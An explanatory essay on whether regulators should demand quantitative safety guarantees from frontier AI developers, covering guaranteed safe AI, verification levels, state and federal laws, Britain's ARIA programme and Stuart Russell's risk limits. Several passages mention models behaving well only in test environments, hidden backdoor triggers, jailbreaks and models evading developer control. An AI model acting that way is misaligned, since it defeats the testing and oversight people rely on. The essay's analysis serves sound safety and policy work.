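# Should Regulators Require Safety Guarantees from Frontier AI Developers if Verifiable Systems Lag in Capability?

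## What it would mean to require a safety guarantee

Frontier developers are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Several governments now require them to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. Some researchers want much stricter laws that would allow a powerful system into use only after its developer has shown, with a stated probability, that it will not cause certain harms. Aircraft makers and nuclear operators already work under roughly similar rules. In AI, engineers can so far produce such assurances only for fairly narrow systems, which do much less than the leading models. The dispute is therefore about both safety and what a country or company would give up by insisting on it.

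A safety guarantee is a checkable argument that a system breaks a stated safety requirement with at most a stated probability, under stated assumptions. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) set out the version of this idea that people now debate, and grouped several older research programmes under the name guaranteed safe AI (GS AI). The paper has seventeen authors, including the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell and the physicist Max Tegmark.

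### The three parts of a guarantee

A guarantee in this sense needs a world model, a safety specification and a verifier. The world model is a mathematical description of how the system's actions affect its surroundings. The safety specification is a mathematical statement of which effects are acceptable. The verifier is a procedure that checks the system against the specification, relative to the world model, and issues a proof certificate or a bound on the probability of failure. For a system S, a world model W and a specification φ, the verifier establishes that P(S breaks φ, according to W) ≤ δ, where δ is the maximum probability of failure that the public, through its regulators, has decided to accept.

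Suppose a controller decides, hour by hour, which generators on a regional power grid run and how much current each line carries. (The numbers here are illustrative.) Its world model contains the physics of power flow, failure rates for lines and generators, and a range of possible demand and weather. Its specification forbids any blackout that hits more than 100,000 homes, and the regulator tolerates a 0.001 chance per year that one happens anyway. The verifier works through the situations that the world model allows and returns a bound of 0.0004 per year, so the controller passes on paper.

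The world model may be wrong, however, and the guarantee has to account for that. Dalrymple and colleagues give the simplest calculation. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, and the system provably meets its specification within the model for n steps, then it meets the specification in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. A year has 8,760 hourly steps. If ε is one in a hundred million, model error adds about 0.0001 to the yearly risk, and the total of roughly 0.0005 stays within the limit. If ε is one in ten million, model error adds about 0.0009, and the total of 0.0013 exceeds the limit, even though the controller and the proof are the same.

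The break-even point is an hourly error rate of about one in fifteen million. The grid's track record is too short to establish that. By the usual statistical rule, N trials without a failure support, at 95% confidence, a failure rate no higher than 3/N, so the engineers would need about 5,000 years of operation in which the model was never wrong. Their confidence has to come from well-understood physics and from deliberate pessimism, which the GS AI definition calls for where feasible. For instance, instead of forecasting demand, the model can allow every demand curve within a generous range, and the verifier must then show that the controller is safe for all of them. This makes the model much harder to falsify. It also forces the controller to hold more generators in reserve than it will probably need, so verification can reduce performance even on a problem that suits it well.

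The definition doesn't restrict how the developer builds the AI itself. A large neural network that no one understands could propose each hour's schedule, as long as a verified component, called a gatekeeper, blocks any action that doesn't meet the specification before it reaches the switches. Dalrymple and colleagues add a monitor that watches for signs that the world model has gone wrong, and a trustworthy backup, since an operator can't just turn off a grid controller in the middle of the day. Any system built so that a verifier can establish a guarantee about it counts as a verifiable design.

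The grid is a relatively easy case because a blackout can be clearly defined. A rule that a chatbot must never give harmful advice is harder to specify. Whether advice does harm depends on who follows it and on many facts about their lives, and people disagree about what counts as harm in borderline cases. A regulator could use a measurable proxy instead, but a capable system that optimises hard for a proxy tends to find ways to satisfy it while still giving harmful advice. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge these problems and expect specifications to get harder to write as systems become more general.

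### Why a clean test is not a guarantee

Developers currently offer a different kind of evidence. They run tests and hire red-teamers, who deliberately try to make a model misbehave. Some also bring in outside auditors to check whether the company did what it said it would do. These methods find real faults, but a test that finds none shows only that the model behaved well on the inputs tried.

Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that covers a million miles without a test driver having to step in, and conclude that its failure rate is probably below one in a million miles. That is a little generous. A car that averages one failure per million miles would still complete a million without failing about 37% of the time, and at 95% confidence the record supports only a rate below about three per million. The more serious problem is that both figures assume road conditions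 stay the same. If other drivers learn that the cars always yield and start cutting in front of them, the test miles no longer represent the conditions the cars face.

The gap between test and use is wider for general-purpose models, because some users try to break them. ChatGPT went through months of detailed evaluation, yet users found ways around its safety precautions within a day of its release. A saboteur could also plant a trigger in a model, and the trigger could be cryptographically hard to detect without knowing what it is. A model might also recognise features specific to the test environment and behave well only there, in which case more testing of the same kind would increase confidence in the model without making it safer.

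Dalrymple and colleagues allow that testing can also produce real bounds if engineers know enough about the system's structure. For example, if two detectors each miss at most one malicious input in a thousand, and their failures are independent, both will miss at most one in a million. But two detectors trained on similar data may well miss the same inputs, which would invalidate the bound. Guarantees depend on assumptions too. Dalrymple and colleagues respond that every safety strategy rests on beliefs about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. That seems right, and useful to a regulator, who can challenge a written assumption, though the assumption may still be false.

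### The ladder of verification

Because there are no sharp boundaries between the methods, the GS AI paper ranks verifiers from 0 to 10 by how much safety each would provide if it worked.

| Level | What the verifier does |
|---|---|
| 0 | Produces no quantitative assurance |
| 1 | Runs ad hoc tests |
| 2 | Runs a standard set of tests, so that outsiders can compare systems |
| 3 | Fills test templates at random to cover more cases |
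| 4 | Generates new inputs automatically, guided by the system's responses, to provoke failures |
| 5 | Does the same while also looking at the system's internal states |
| 6 | Samples in a way that would cover every possible input if it ran forever |
| 7 | Combines levels 5 and 6, searching the most worrying regions first |
| 8 | Adds a formula for how much remains uncovered after a finite run |
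| 9 | Establishes a sound upper bound on the probability of failure, including proofs that it is zero within the world model |
| 10 | Does the same with a proof short enough for people to read and check |

Strong guarantees begin at level 8. Developers mostly rely on ordinary testing and red-teaming, which fall in the lower half of the scale. The step from level 7 to level 8 matters most for a legal requirement, because below level 8 a developer can always say that it searched hard for failures, and no one can tell how much it left unsearched.

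The strongest guarantees are hard to produce. Proving even simple properties of ordinary software takes highly specialised labour, though Dalrymple and colleagues hope that AI systems confined to theorem-proving will do much of it. Checking a formal proof is much easier than finding one, and a program of a few hundred lines can check a proof of any length. An agency could therefore check a certificate itself without understanding the AI system or following the proof.

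The paper has similar scales for the other two parts. World models range from none, through a black-box simulator learned from data, to models that experts have fully audited or that follow verifiably from physical law. Specifications range from the intuitions of a panel of human judges to a complete formal account of everything people want. A law that required a level 9 verifier but set no standard for the world model or the specification could be satisfied by a valid proof about a simulator nobody had examined.

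### What the law asks of frontier developers now

The European Union enacted its AI Act in June 2024, and its duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025. A voluntary Code of Practice spells out these duties for the most powerful models. Under the code, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* (2026), developers keep a safety framework, assess and reduce severe risks, protect the model and report incidents. California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, requires published frameworks, protection for whistleblowers and, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), reports of critical safety incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, takes effect on 1 January 2027 with similar duties and a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents. Illinois's SB 315, signed on 6 July 2026, also takes effect on 1 January 2027. *Illinois Enacts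 AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) identifies the law's yearly audit by an independent third party as new. The audits start on 1 January 2028, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026).

None of these laws requires a quantitative guarantee. CSIS compared nine frameworks, some statutory, some voluntary or defunct, and found four duties common to all: a safety framework, a risk assessment, measures to reduce the risk, and publication. Under the amended RAISE text from the New York State Senate (2026), the developer defines the thresholds at which it considers a model capable of causing a catastrophe and describes how it will respond. The Illinois auditor checks compliance, so a company could pass every audit without anyone having estimated how likely its safeguards are to fail.

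The New York text already contains half of what a guarantee needs. It defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material" risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than fifty people, or destroys more than a billion dollars of property, through, for example, help with a biological weapon, an unsupervised cyberattack or a model evading its developer's control. Safety engineers describe tolerable danger with a societal risk curve, which pairs each size of accident with a maximum yearly frequency. The New York text gives a size but no frequency, so to require a guarantee, a legislature would have to set that frequency and place the burden of meeting it on the developer.

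A law requiring safety guarantees would also need terms precise enough to prove things about, which takes more than political will. Khan's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examines OpenAI's proposal for a federal law line by line and finds that loss of control, one of the proposal's central concerns, has no agreed method of measurement. OpenAI's plan includes a compulsory government evaluation before release, but the evaluator could not block the release. Anthropic has proposed a regime in which the government could, but by Khan's description, that regime would still rely on testing rather than a guarantee of safety.

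Federal law has not moved toward requiring a guarantee. In spring 2026 Kevin Hassett, director of the White House's National Economic Council, spoke of an order that would allow risky models to reach the public only after they had been "proven safe". According to CSIS, the order issued in June set up a voluntary scheme. The leading bill in Congress, the FRONTIER Act, would require independent audits and incident reports. It would also let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model that presents "an imminent catastrophic risk", according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). A guarantee requirement would instead make the developer show that a model is safe before proceeding, without the government first having to find danger.

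In October and November 2026, the politics changed more than the law. Democrats won both houses of Congress, and *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Representative Lori Trahan is rewriting the FRONTIER Act so that it would override only weaker state laws and add audit duties for AI systems that help build their successors. New York opened its registration portal. On 2 December, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) still described the states as acting without comprehensive federal legislation.

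### Why competitiveness may be the crux

Much of the opposition to requiring safety guarantees depends on the capability gap, which is how far verifiable designs trail the best unverified systems. If verifiable designs matched the best unverified models at everything, requiring guarantees would add some paperwork and computing time, and few would object. If they trailed by a decade, the requirement would keep the most useful systems off the market, and every rival who ignored it would pull ahead.

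Some people's views don't depend on the size of the capability gap. Those who hold that developers must prove safety whatever the sacrifice would require guarantees however large the gap, and those who think the available guarantees miss the main dangers would be little reassured if it closed. Among people between these positions, the disagreement depends on four questions.

The size of the capability gap between verifiable and other systems depends on how it is measured. A verified grid controller might waste a few per cent of its fuel. A verified general-purpose assistant may be impossible to build, in which case a figure for lost performance would mean little. Measuring the gap in months of delay or share of economic value can give different answers again.

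The effect of a national rule depends on what rivals do, because it binds only the companies within its reach. If competing countries adopt it too, or would have held back anyway, everyone bears the same safety tax, the extra cost or lost performance of making a system safer. Otherwise, those countries gain a lead, and the least careful developers may end up with the most dangerous systems.

Requiring a safety guarantee could push unverified models into places, companies or forms that the rule does not cover, which economists call leakage. New York's heavier duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue whose models took more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train, so smaller companies and smaller models fall outside them. Open-weight models, whose developers publish the trained parameters for anyone to run or modify, are even harder to regulate because no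 one can recall the copies.

A legislature could require guarantees for every frontier model, or only for uses where a failure would be grave and the specification is fairly easy to write, such as power grids or machines that synthesise DNA. The narrower rule would cost much less and give companies less reason to leave. But a general-purpose model would need no guarantee until someone connected it to one of the listed uses, and a model that helps a stranger design a pathogen in a chat window may never be connected to any of them.

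## The view that guaranteed systems can compete and should be required

The most optimistic advocates of a legal requirement think it would burden developers much less than its critics fear. Dalrymple and colleagues argue that above some threshold of risk or capability, developers should have to demonstrate a guarantee with enough evidence to justify high confidence in the system. They also argue that guaranteed safe AI could plausibly provide such guarantees while staying competitive with AI without them.

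They don't set a numerical threshold, but they expect strong guarantees to become increasingly important from level 3 upward on Anthropic's AI Safety Levels, a scale of danger loosely modelled on laboratory biosafety levels. A level 3 model substantially raises the risk of catastrophic misuse compared with what people could do without AI, or shows some low-level ability to act on its own. A rule based on that scale would depend on what a model can do, so it would also cover chat assistants that a list of high-stakes uses might miss.

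Proponents draw on older branches of engineering to argue for requiring a theory of why a system is safe, as well as a good record. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade. Once engineers understood the theory better, the failure rate fell below 0.4% per decade, and the safer bridges carried traffic just as well. The comparison is encouraging, but bridge builders had generations to work out the theory, and we can't infer from their experience how long the equivalent will take for AI.

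### Why the cost might fall

Companies have a reason to skip any expensive safety measure, and especially thorough testing, because they have to pay for it again with each new model. Dalrymple and colleagues expect most of the cost of guaranteed safe AI to come early, in writing specifications and building verification tools, after which checking each new system would cost comparatively little.

Suppose, with invented figures, that a full round of testing costs £10 million per model, while the GS AI route costs £150 million once and then £2 million per model. Testing costs less in total for up to eighteen models. From the nineteenth, the GS AI route costs less, and the saving grows by £8 million with each further model. Individual companies may not want to spend the £150 million, especially if rivals can then copy the tools, but a government could pay for the shared tools.

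The calculation assumes that one specification serves all nineteen models. That is plausible for a grid controller, since the definition of a blackout won't change much from year to year. But a general-purpose assistant gains new abilities with each release, and each ability may require additions to the specification and the world model, in which case more of the cost would recur.

Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that people could verify a system much cleverer than themselves. The world model is like the rules of chess, which fit on a page even though nobody can write down compactly how a strong chess program picks its moves. Someone checking whether a plan leads to a forbidden outcome needs the rules and the plan, but doesn't need to know how the AI came up with it. So where a domain's rules are simple, the AI can improve without the world model becoming more complicated. Dalrymple and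 colleagues acknowledge that whether a given domain is like chess in this respect is an empirical question.

Developers could also prove safety for shorter periods, such as showing that a grid controller is safe for one week and having it switch to a safe mode unless they verify it again before the week ends. A proof covering the 168 hourly steps in a week is a smaller task than one covering the 8,760 in a year. The risk of an error in the world model still adds up over the year, but engineers can correct the model at each renewal.

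Guarantees might also make it easier for rivals to abide by the same rule, because each side could check the other's certificates without having to trust it. Dalrymple and colleagues compare this with nuclear treaties, several of which became possible largely because each party could verify that the others weren't diverting nuclear activities to military use. *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann's 2026 plan for a British research programme that she directs, adds the condition that outsiders need good reason to believe a proof concerns the system actually in use. Inspectors who count warheads face a similar problem, though AI systems are easier to swap because they are files.

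Even if the most ambitious proposals fail, Dalrymple and colleagues expect some smaller ones to work, such as verified cybersecurity, remote off-switches, and geofencing that keeps a machine inside a set area. A legislature could require these without waiting for the more ambitious ones.

Most of these arguments are about the cost of producing a guarantee, though. A guarantee could be cheap to produce and still leave the guaranteed system worse at its job than an unverified rival. The GS AI paper is a position paper and includes no experiment comparing the two. Two of its co-authors had argued a year earlier that verified systems need not perform worse at all.

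### Proof as the only path

Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) argued in *Provably safe systems* that mathematical proof is the only path to controllable artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people across nearly all intellectual work. They reasoned that because no system, however intelligent, can prove a falsehood or do something provably impossible, people could safely use the work of an AI they don't trust if it comes with a proof they can check.

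In their scheme, people write the specification, with AI helping them spot omissions. A powerful, untrusted AI then searches for a program that does the job and a proof that the program meets the specification. A small checker, which the AI had no part in writing, verifies the proof. The program may run only if the proof is valid, so nobody needs to find out whether an invalid proof was a mistake or an attempt to deceive them. Computer scientists call a program that comes with such a proof "proof-carrying code", an idea from the 1990s.

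The scheme depends on proofs being far easier to check than to find. A formal proof is a list of steps, each of which must be an axiom or follow from earlier steps by a fixed set of rules. The checker goes through the list once, so its work grows in proportion to the proof's length, but the number of possible lists to search grows exponentially with length. For a 1,000-bit proof, the checker reads 1,000 bits, while a blind search has 2¹⁰⁰⁰ candidates, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

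A mathematician who splits the theorem into two halves of 500 bits each has only 2⁵⁰⁰ + 2⁵⁰⁰ candidates to search. That is still far too many, but it is about 2⁴⁹⁹ times fewer than in a blind search of all 1,000 bits, and the halves can be split again. Good programmers similarly reason about a large program one function at a time. Tegmark and Omohundro think language models will be good at this kind of splitting, and that machine learning will therefore transform theorem-proving as it transformed chess and Go.

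If so, machines do most of the extra work that safety requires, work that specialists did until recently. Nora Ammann, in SoTA Letters' *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone*, writes that verifying seL4, a small operating-system kernel, took about 27 person-years for 9,300 lines of code, or roughly a line and a half per working day. She also cites a 2025 benchmark of more than 12,000 specifications on which off-the-shelf models, given only the specification, wrote verified code for 82% of the tasks in their best proof language, but for only 44% and 27% in two others. These results vary too much to quote only the highest figure. The models were also given the specifications, and Ammann considers it hard to get the specification and its assumptions right for a real system.

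The optimists' most interesting argument about the capability gap is that progress in unverified AI makes verification easier, because unverified models can write the proofs. But that progress also raises the performance that verified systems have to match, and there is no guarantee that verification will get easier fast enough to close the gap.

Tegmark and Omohundro argue that neural networks are special because of how they learn. Once trained, a network is just one way of running a computation, and ordinary software can be as fast. So if engineers can extract the algorithm a network has learned and rewrite it as ordinary code, they can verify the code and, on this argument, should expect no loss of performance.

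Extraction is the hard part. An AI could write out its own knowledge as code, but Tegmark and Omohundro concede that this may require AGI-level intelligence, and some researchers think that would be too late. Alternatively, a second AI could study the inside of the trained network, an approach known as mechanistic interpretability, and translate what it finds into code. Tegmark (2023) described a small success in his December talk *Provably Safe AI*. He and Ziming Liu trained a network to add binary numbers, and an automated tool turned the network into Python code. They then moved the code into a verification language and proved that it adds all numbers correctly, including those absent from the training data.

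Tegmark called the addition case a toy example, which is fair. Addition has an exact definition and a short algorithm. Nobody has a comparable definition of a good answer to a medical question, and it isn't clear that a large language model contains a compact algorithm for producing one. Tegmark guesses that the vast majority of a large model's parameters store facts, so only a small part would need a proof. The claim that verified software would perform just as well depends on extraction succeeding at that scale.

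They base their argument that proof is the *only* path on Gödel's completeness theorem, by which any statement true in all models of a set of axioms can be proved from those axioms. They reason that because a computer has finitely many states, any safety property without a proof can be violated by some sequence of events. A sufficiently capable and hostile AI may well find that sequence.

The logic holds for an idealised machine, but it concerns only whether a proof exists. A developer may have a perfectly safe system without a known proof, since the shortest proof may be too long for anyone to find. Tegmark and Omohundro reply that people must then rely on evidence, which a clever adversary can manufacture. This is a good reason to prefer proofs when someone is trying to fool you, but it gives less reason to reject other evidence everywhere. It is also disputed how much a proof about a computer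 covers in the physical world. Dalrymple and colleagues were more cautious a year later, and allowed that GS AI may not be the only route to quantitative guarantees.

Tegmark and Omohundro want a law like the one for drug approval. Before a company may sell a drug in the United States, it must satisfy experts at the Food and Drug Administration that the drug meets safety standards. A developer of potentially harmful AI would have to do the same for its systems. Tegmark and Omohundro expect this requirement to draw large private investment into safety research, as drug approval did in medicine. Tegmark is bluntest in his talk, where he says that AGI without at least quantitative safety bounds should be illegal.

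Enforcement would differ from drug approval because makers of powerful chips would have to build hardware that runs only programs with a valid proof of compliance. In the proposal's example, terrorists use AI to design a virus, order its DNA and spread it by drone. The design software, the DNA synthesiser and the drone would each stop without a proof of safety. The same hardware would constrain people who download an open-weight model, so the rule would apply even to users inspectors could not find. This would require a global standard for chips, which makes it by far the most demanding part of the proposal.

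Tegmark and Omohundro's case depends only partly on guarantees being cheap. They would accept "possibly large amounts of expense" to avoid extinction, and they ask how many trillions of dollars human survival is worth. Dalrymple and colleagues rely more on the claim that guaranteed systems can compete, because they hope companies will have little incentive to evade the rule.

### Britain's practical test

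The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public body that funds ambitious research, has committed £59 million to a programme to find out whether guaranteed AI works in practice, according to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page. Dalrymple designed the programme and ran it until spring 2026. Its founding thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024), describes how people commonly dismiss quantitative guarantees as impossible, or as too slow and not valuable enough compared with using frontier models directly.

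He proposed to build a gatekeeper out of frontier models. One set of models would help experts write a mathematical model of the task and its safety criteria, in a form that teams of people could audit. Another set would search for proofs. The last step would be to adapt a frontier model into a neural network simple enough to verify. ARIA therefore expected to deploy verified neural networks, unlike Tegmark and Omohundro.

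Dalrymple argued that unreliability already keeps AI out of commercially valuable work. Companies can tolerate mistakes in advertising or entertainment, but much less so in running an electricity grid or a clinical trial. In such fields a guaranteed system may have no unverified competitors, because nobody would dare to use them. He organised the programme around three sceptical claims, each with a demonstration meant to refute it.

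| Sceptical claim | Planned demonstration | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody can formally specify what safety means in the real world | A tool with which experts who aren't mathematicians can model their own systems, such as grids or epidemics, and write specifications | ARIA has enlarged this strand, which runs to the end of 2027 |
| Training an AI that provably meets such a specification would not be economically competitive | A learned controller for a complex system, tested in simulation, with proven risk bounds and better results than uncertified controllers | ARIA has cancelled this strand |
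| Nobody would use such systems, because the economy would adopt mainstream AI | An organisation that runs a gatekeeper-protected system in everyday production | ARIA has redirected this strand to cybersecurity |

The planned test of competitiveness was narrower than the claim it was meant to refute. A verified grid controller that beat uncertified ones would have been good evidence about grid control but weak evidence about general-purpose assistants, where the capability gap is likely to be widest. Dalrymple also did not think that guaranteed AI had to match unverified AI. In his game-theoretic model, rivals could rationally agree to use only guaranteed systems if these made full use of AI safe within 15 years and, until then, delivered more than 5% of unconstrained AI's potential value.

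### Why ARIA changed course

ARIA announced in November 2025 that it had stopped the machine-learning strand. According to its *Safeguarded AI* funding page, ARIA had planned to pay up to five teams to spend three and a half months writing full proposals, and then to award £18 million to a single non-profit. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that he would more likely than not have chosen none of the applicants. The last four or five frontier models had all exceeded his expectations, and he now expected many of the capabilities the strand was meant to develop to "come online soon by default".

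Critics of guarantees can't fairly cite this change as a finding that verified systems failed to compete. Dalrymple's reason for it is closer to Tegmark and Omohundro's prediction that ordinary AI progress would supply the proving ability, and ARIA moved the £18 million to tools that models with that ability would use. But the programme lost the strand that was going to compare certified controllers with uncertified ones. That was its most direct test of whether verified systems can compete, which is the question that matters most to a regulator.

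ARIA redirected the applications strand for a different reason. It had wanted to show companies a way of deploying AI that carried much less risk than open access to a general-purpose chat model. The plan relied on the hypothesis that developers might not make high-risk AI with both civilian and harmful uses openly available, which ARIA considered false by 2026. A safer way to deploy AI does little to prevent catastrophic misuse if the riskier way remains available, however well the guaranteed system performs. ARIA dropped a planned call for physical applications and let the existing projects finish. Later in 2026 it put £22 million into eight projects that use AI to help prove software and hardware secure.

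Ammann, who had helped shape the programme from the start, had taken over from Dalrymple by the end of April 2026. The timing was normal, since ARIA's directors typically serve for three years, according to the agency's *Term-limited by design* (2026). The programme originally aimed for a consensus that powerful AI should be deployed only through verifiable gatekeepers. In her May 2026 thesis, Ammann writes that timely international consensus on this has become less likely, and that the programme will concentrate on societal resilience instead. In practice, this means hardening the software and infrastructure that a hostile AI or its user might attack.

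This reason does concern competition, but between countries and companies rather than between designs. Even if a verified controller matched its rivals, the consensus could still fail, because states and companies are racing to build general-purpose models. According to the episode notes for The Cognitive Revolution's *Alignment with Awakening*, a 2026 podcast interview, Dalrymple now thinks a general slowdown is no longer an option, and blames China's drive to end its dependence on foreign chipmaking equipment. He still considers agreements against misuse feasible.

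Mint's *‘We will be outcompeted’* reports that in January 2026 Dalrymple said the science needed to assume advanced AI systems are reliable was unlikely to arrive in time "given the economic pressure", and that the next best thing was to control and mitigate the downsides. Of everything he has said since 2024, this counts most heavily against the optimistic view. He expects the guarantees to come too late, and a developer that has to wait for them will have trouble competing, however good its eventual product is. An advocate could reply that a legal requirement would relieve this pressure, at least among the companies it covers.

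Dalrymple has also become much less worried, for reasons unrelated to competitiveness. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* reports that in January 2026 he cut his estimate of the probability that AI causes human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%, even assuming no further progress on alignment, the effort to match models' goals to people's. By the time of the podcast it was below 5%, because he had come to believe that recent models were developing something like wisdom. According to the episode notes, he admits that he can't transfer his evidence for this to anyone else, so a legislature has little reason to lower its own estimate on his account. But anyone who shares his confidence will accept fewer sacrifices for a guarantee.

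In the interview he described the surviving idea as treating unsafe AI "kind of like uranium". Engineers keep the large model inside a container and have it produce software, or small neural networks that each do one thing, together with proofs that these meet certain criteria. Only the proven products leave the container, and nobody tries to prove that the large model is safe. A legal requirement modelled on this would permit frontier models as tools for making verified products, but a chatbot that talks directly to the public would have no certificate.

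The notes also include Dalrymple's rough estimate that provably safe work could eventually extend to 5–12% of GDP. That would be an enormous industry, and enough to justify ARIA's £59 million. But it would leave out about nine-tenths of the economy, and a law requiring guarantees from every frontier model would either keep those models out of that part or delay their use there until developers had a kind of proof that Dalrymple's estimate doesn't include.

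## The view that developers must prove safety whatever it costs

Stuart Russell, who co-wrote both the GS AI paper and the field's standard textbook, would require proof of safety even if no guaranteed system could compete. Russell (2023), in *Stuart Russell Testifies on AI Regulation at U.S. Senate Hearing*, told senators that in aviation, medicine and nuclear power, providers must show that a product meets stated safety criteria before anyone may sell it. If that's not possible, he said, "so be it."

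An American company can generally release a model unless someone shows that it is dangerous, so the company has more freedom when the model is poorly understood. Russell's rule would reverse this by keeping a model off the market if nobody understands it.

Russell concedes that nobody knows how to write a rule that would prohibit exactly those systems that could cause extinction, so he would start with "red lines", behaviours that almost everyone agrees are unacceptable. *Written Statement of Stuart Russell* (Russell, 2023) lists systems that copy themselves, break into other computers, reveal classified information or defame real people. A company whose system crossed a red line would have to withdraw it at once and, according to *Spies, scientists, defense officials, and tech founders can't agree* (Taylor, 2023), pay a fine of 10% of its annual revenue. Every copy of an open-weight model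 would have to register itself and contain code that lets a regulator shut it down.

Russell wants the red lines to be clear enough for software to detect violations automatically, but some of his examples are not that clear. A statement is defamatory only if it is false, so a proof that a chatbot will never defame anyone would need a world model containing the truth about everyone. Breaking into other computers is much easier to define. He also calls the red lines necessary but not sufficient, since a system could cross none of them and still be dangerous.

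He also asked the senators to license AI providers, and called for licensing again in June 2026. He doesn't think a licence need be onerous, since an American restaurant needs about ten permits and some 50,000 restaurants still open every year. Also in June 2026, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend its Fable 5 model three days after release because of the cyberattack abilities it had shown in testing. The government lifted the restrictions a couple of weeks later, according to Gilman's *Waiting for the AI Chernobyl*.

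Kahn (2026), in *Decision on Anthropic’s Fable and Mythos models*, argued that the United States now had a licensing regime but didn't want to admit it. In August the administration reportedly finished a voluntary framework for frontier models but declined to publish it. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) calls the framework voluntary in name only. Russell's proposed rule is different because the public would know in advance what a developer has to show.

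### One in 100 million

NDTV's *"Chernobyl-Scale Disaster" Warning In AI Guru Stuart Russell's Note To World* reports that Russell wants governments to set an acceptable level of risk for each type of consequence. For extinction, he proposes about one in 100 million per year. PC Gamer's *The guy who literally wrote the textbook on AI* quotes his December 2025 pre-trial testimony in Elon Musk's lawsuit against Sam Altman, where he derived this figure from the background risk people already face from events such as asteroid impacts.

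With about 8.2 billion people alive, Russell's limit of a one in 100 million yearly risk of killing everyone amounts to 82 expected deaths a year. Existing safety rules are, if anything, stricter. Britain's safety regulator treats the risk from an industrial site as intolerable if an accident killing fifty or more people is more likely than once in 5,000 years. If the permitted frequency falls in proportion to the number of deaths, the limit for killing everyone is roughly one in 800 billion a year, so Russell's limit is about 8,000 times more lenient.

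Reports of Stuart Russell's talks give different figures for his comparison with nuclear power. The New World's *Germansplaining* reports that he cited an accepted meltdown risk of one in a million per year in Munich, while Mint's *AI pioneer Stuart Russell warns of catastrophic risks at New Delhi summit* (2026) gives one in 10 million for European plants. His December 2023 statement to the Senate names nuclear power as a model without giving a figure. The American nuclear regulator's benchmark for damage to a reactor's core is looser than either, at about one in 10,000 per reactor per year. The argument about extinction doesn't depend on which figure is right.

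In his testimony, Russell compared his limit with risk estimates of around 25%, and said that the heads of Anthropic, Google and Google DeepMind had all given numbers in that range. The Munich report cites estimates of about one in ten from some chief executives. In New Delhi, Russell said that engineers at the leading companies had told him 60 or 70%, and that the industry was off by "a factor of 10 to 50 million".

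That factor comes from dividing one number by the other, which isn't quite fair. Russell's limit is a yearly rate, whereas the executives seem to be giving the chance that AI ever causes a catastrophe, or does so over some unstated period. Spreading each of their estimates evenly over a number of years gives a better comparison.

| Estimated risk | Times over the limit, divided directly | Spread over 10 years | Spread over 50 years |
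|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10 million | 1 million | 210,000 |
| 25% | 25 million | 2.8 million | 570,000 |
| 60% | 60 million | 8.8 million | 1.8 million |

The correction lowers the ratio by a factor of ten or a hundred but doesn't change the conclusion. Even if the 25% estimate is a thousand times too high, the risk over ten years is still 2,500 times the limit.

Russell admits, however, that the estimates are guesses. He said it was very difficult to put a scientifically reliable percentage on the risk, partly because nobody understands how the systems work. His argument depends only on the weaker claim that nobody has given a reason to believe the risk is near one in 100 million.

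A regulator would also have to turn a limit on the risk to humanity into a limit for each product. If it divided the allowed risk equally among a hundred frontier models, the developer of each would have to show a yearly risk below one in 10 billion. Russell doesn't say how he would divide it.

### Why the capability gap doesn't matter much on this view

In *AI*, a talk to fellow safety researchers, Russell (2024) said companies tell him that they can't make a high-confidence statement about the safety of their systems, and that if the law required one, China would take over the world. He replied that the companies had chosen a technology about which nobody can make such statements, and that this is their problem, not the human race's.

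He compares them to an imaginary aviation industry that gave up on machines and bred ever larger birds to carry passengers. When the regulator asks for evidence of safety, the breeders say they can't provide any, because they don't know how the birds work, and the birds keep eating the passengers or dropping them in the ocean. People would tell the breeders to try a different kind of aircraft rather than conclude that the safety standard was too high.

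Suppose the best assistant that a verifier could certify did 30% of the work of the best unverified one. On Russell's view, the public was never entitled to the other 70%, because the companies obtained it by building something whose behaviour they can't predict. An economist might instead count it as a loss caused by the law. For Russell, a wider gap means that more of the current performance comes from unsafe methods, which is a reason to regulate sooner.

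I think this goes slightly too far. The gap measures how much of current performance is unproven, and an unproven system may be safe, since the verification tools could be immature. But Russell's rule puts the burden of proof on the developer because outsiders can't tell which unproven systems are safe.

He also disputes that strict rules make an industry less competitive. Stellar Moments' *Stuart Russell on Why AI Safety Needs a Voice Beyond Big Tech* (2026), a summary of a January webinar, reports his example of the Boeing 737 Max. Boeing bypassed parts of the certification process to get the aircraft to market quickly. Two crashes killed 346 people, and the affair cost roughly $80 billion and gave Airbus the lead for years. The case is good evidence against weakening certification where it works, but it is less informative about a certificate that nobody yet knows how to earn.

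In his 2024 talk, Russell suggested "formal oracles" as a third option if the choice ever comes down to shutting AI off or "driving off the cliff". Their only job would be to choose the next valid step in a proof or calculation. Such a system can only derive true consequences of what people give it, so he thinks it would be fairly easy to prove safe and still enormously valuable.

Benefits still matter when a government decides how much risk to allow. In Russell's nuclear example, people accept some risk of a meltdown because the benefit is clear. If frontier AI saved a million lives a year through better medicine, that would justify an extinction risk of up to about one in 8,200 a year, counting only expected deaths among people now alive. That is more than 12,000 times Russell's limit.

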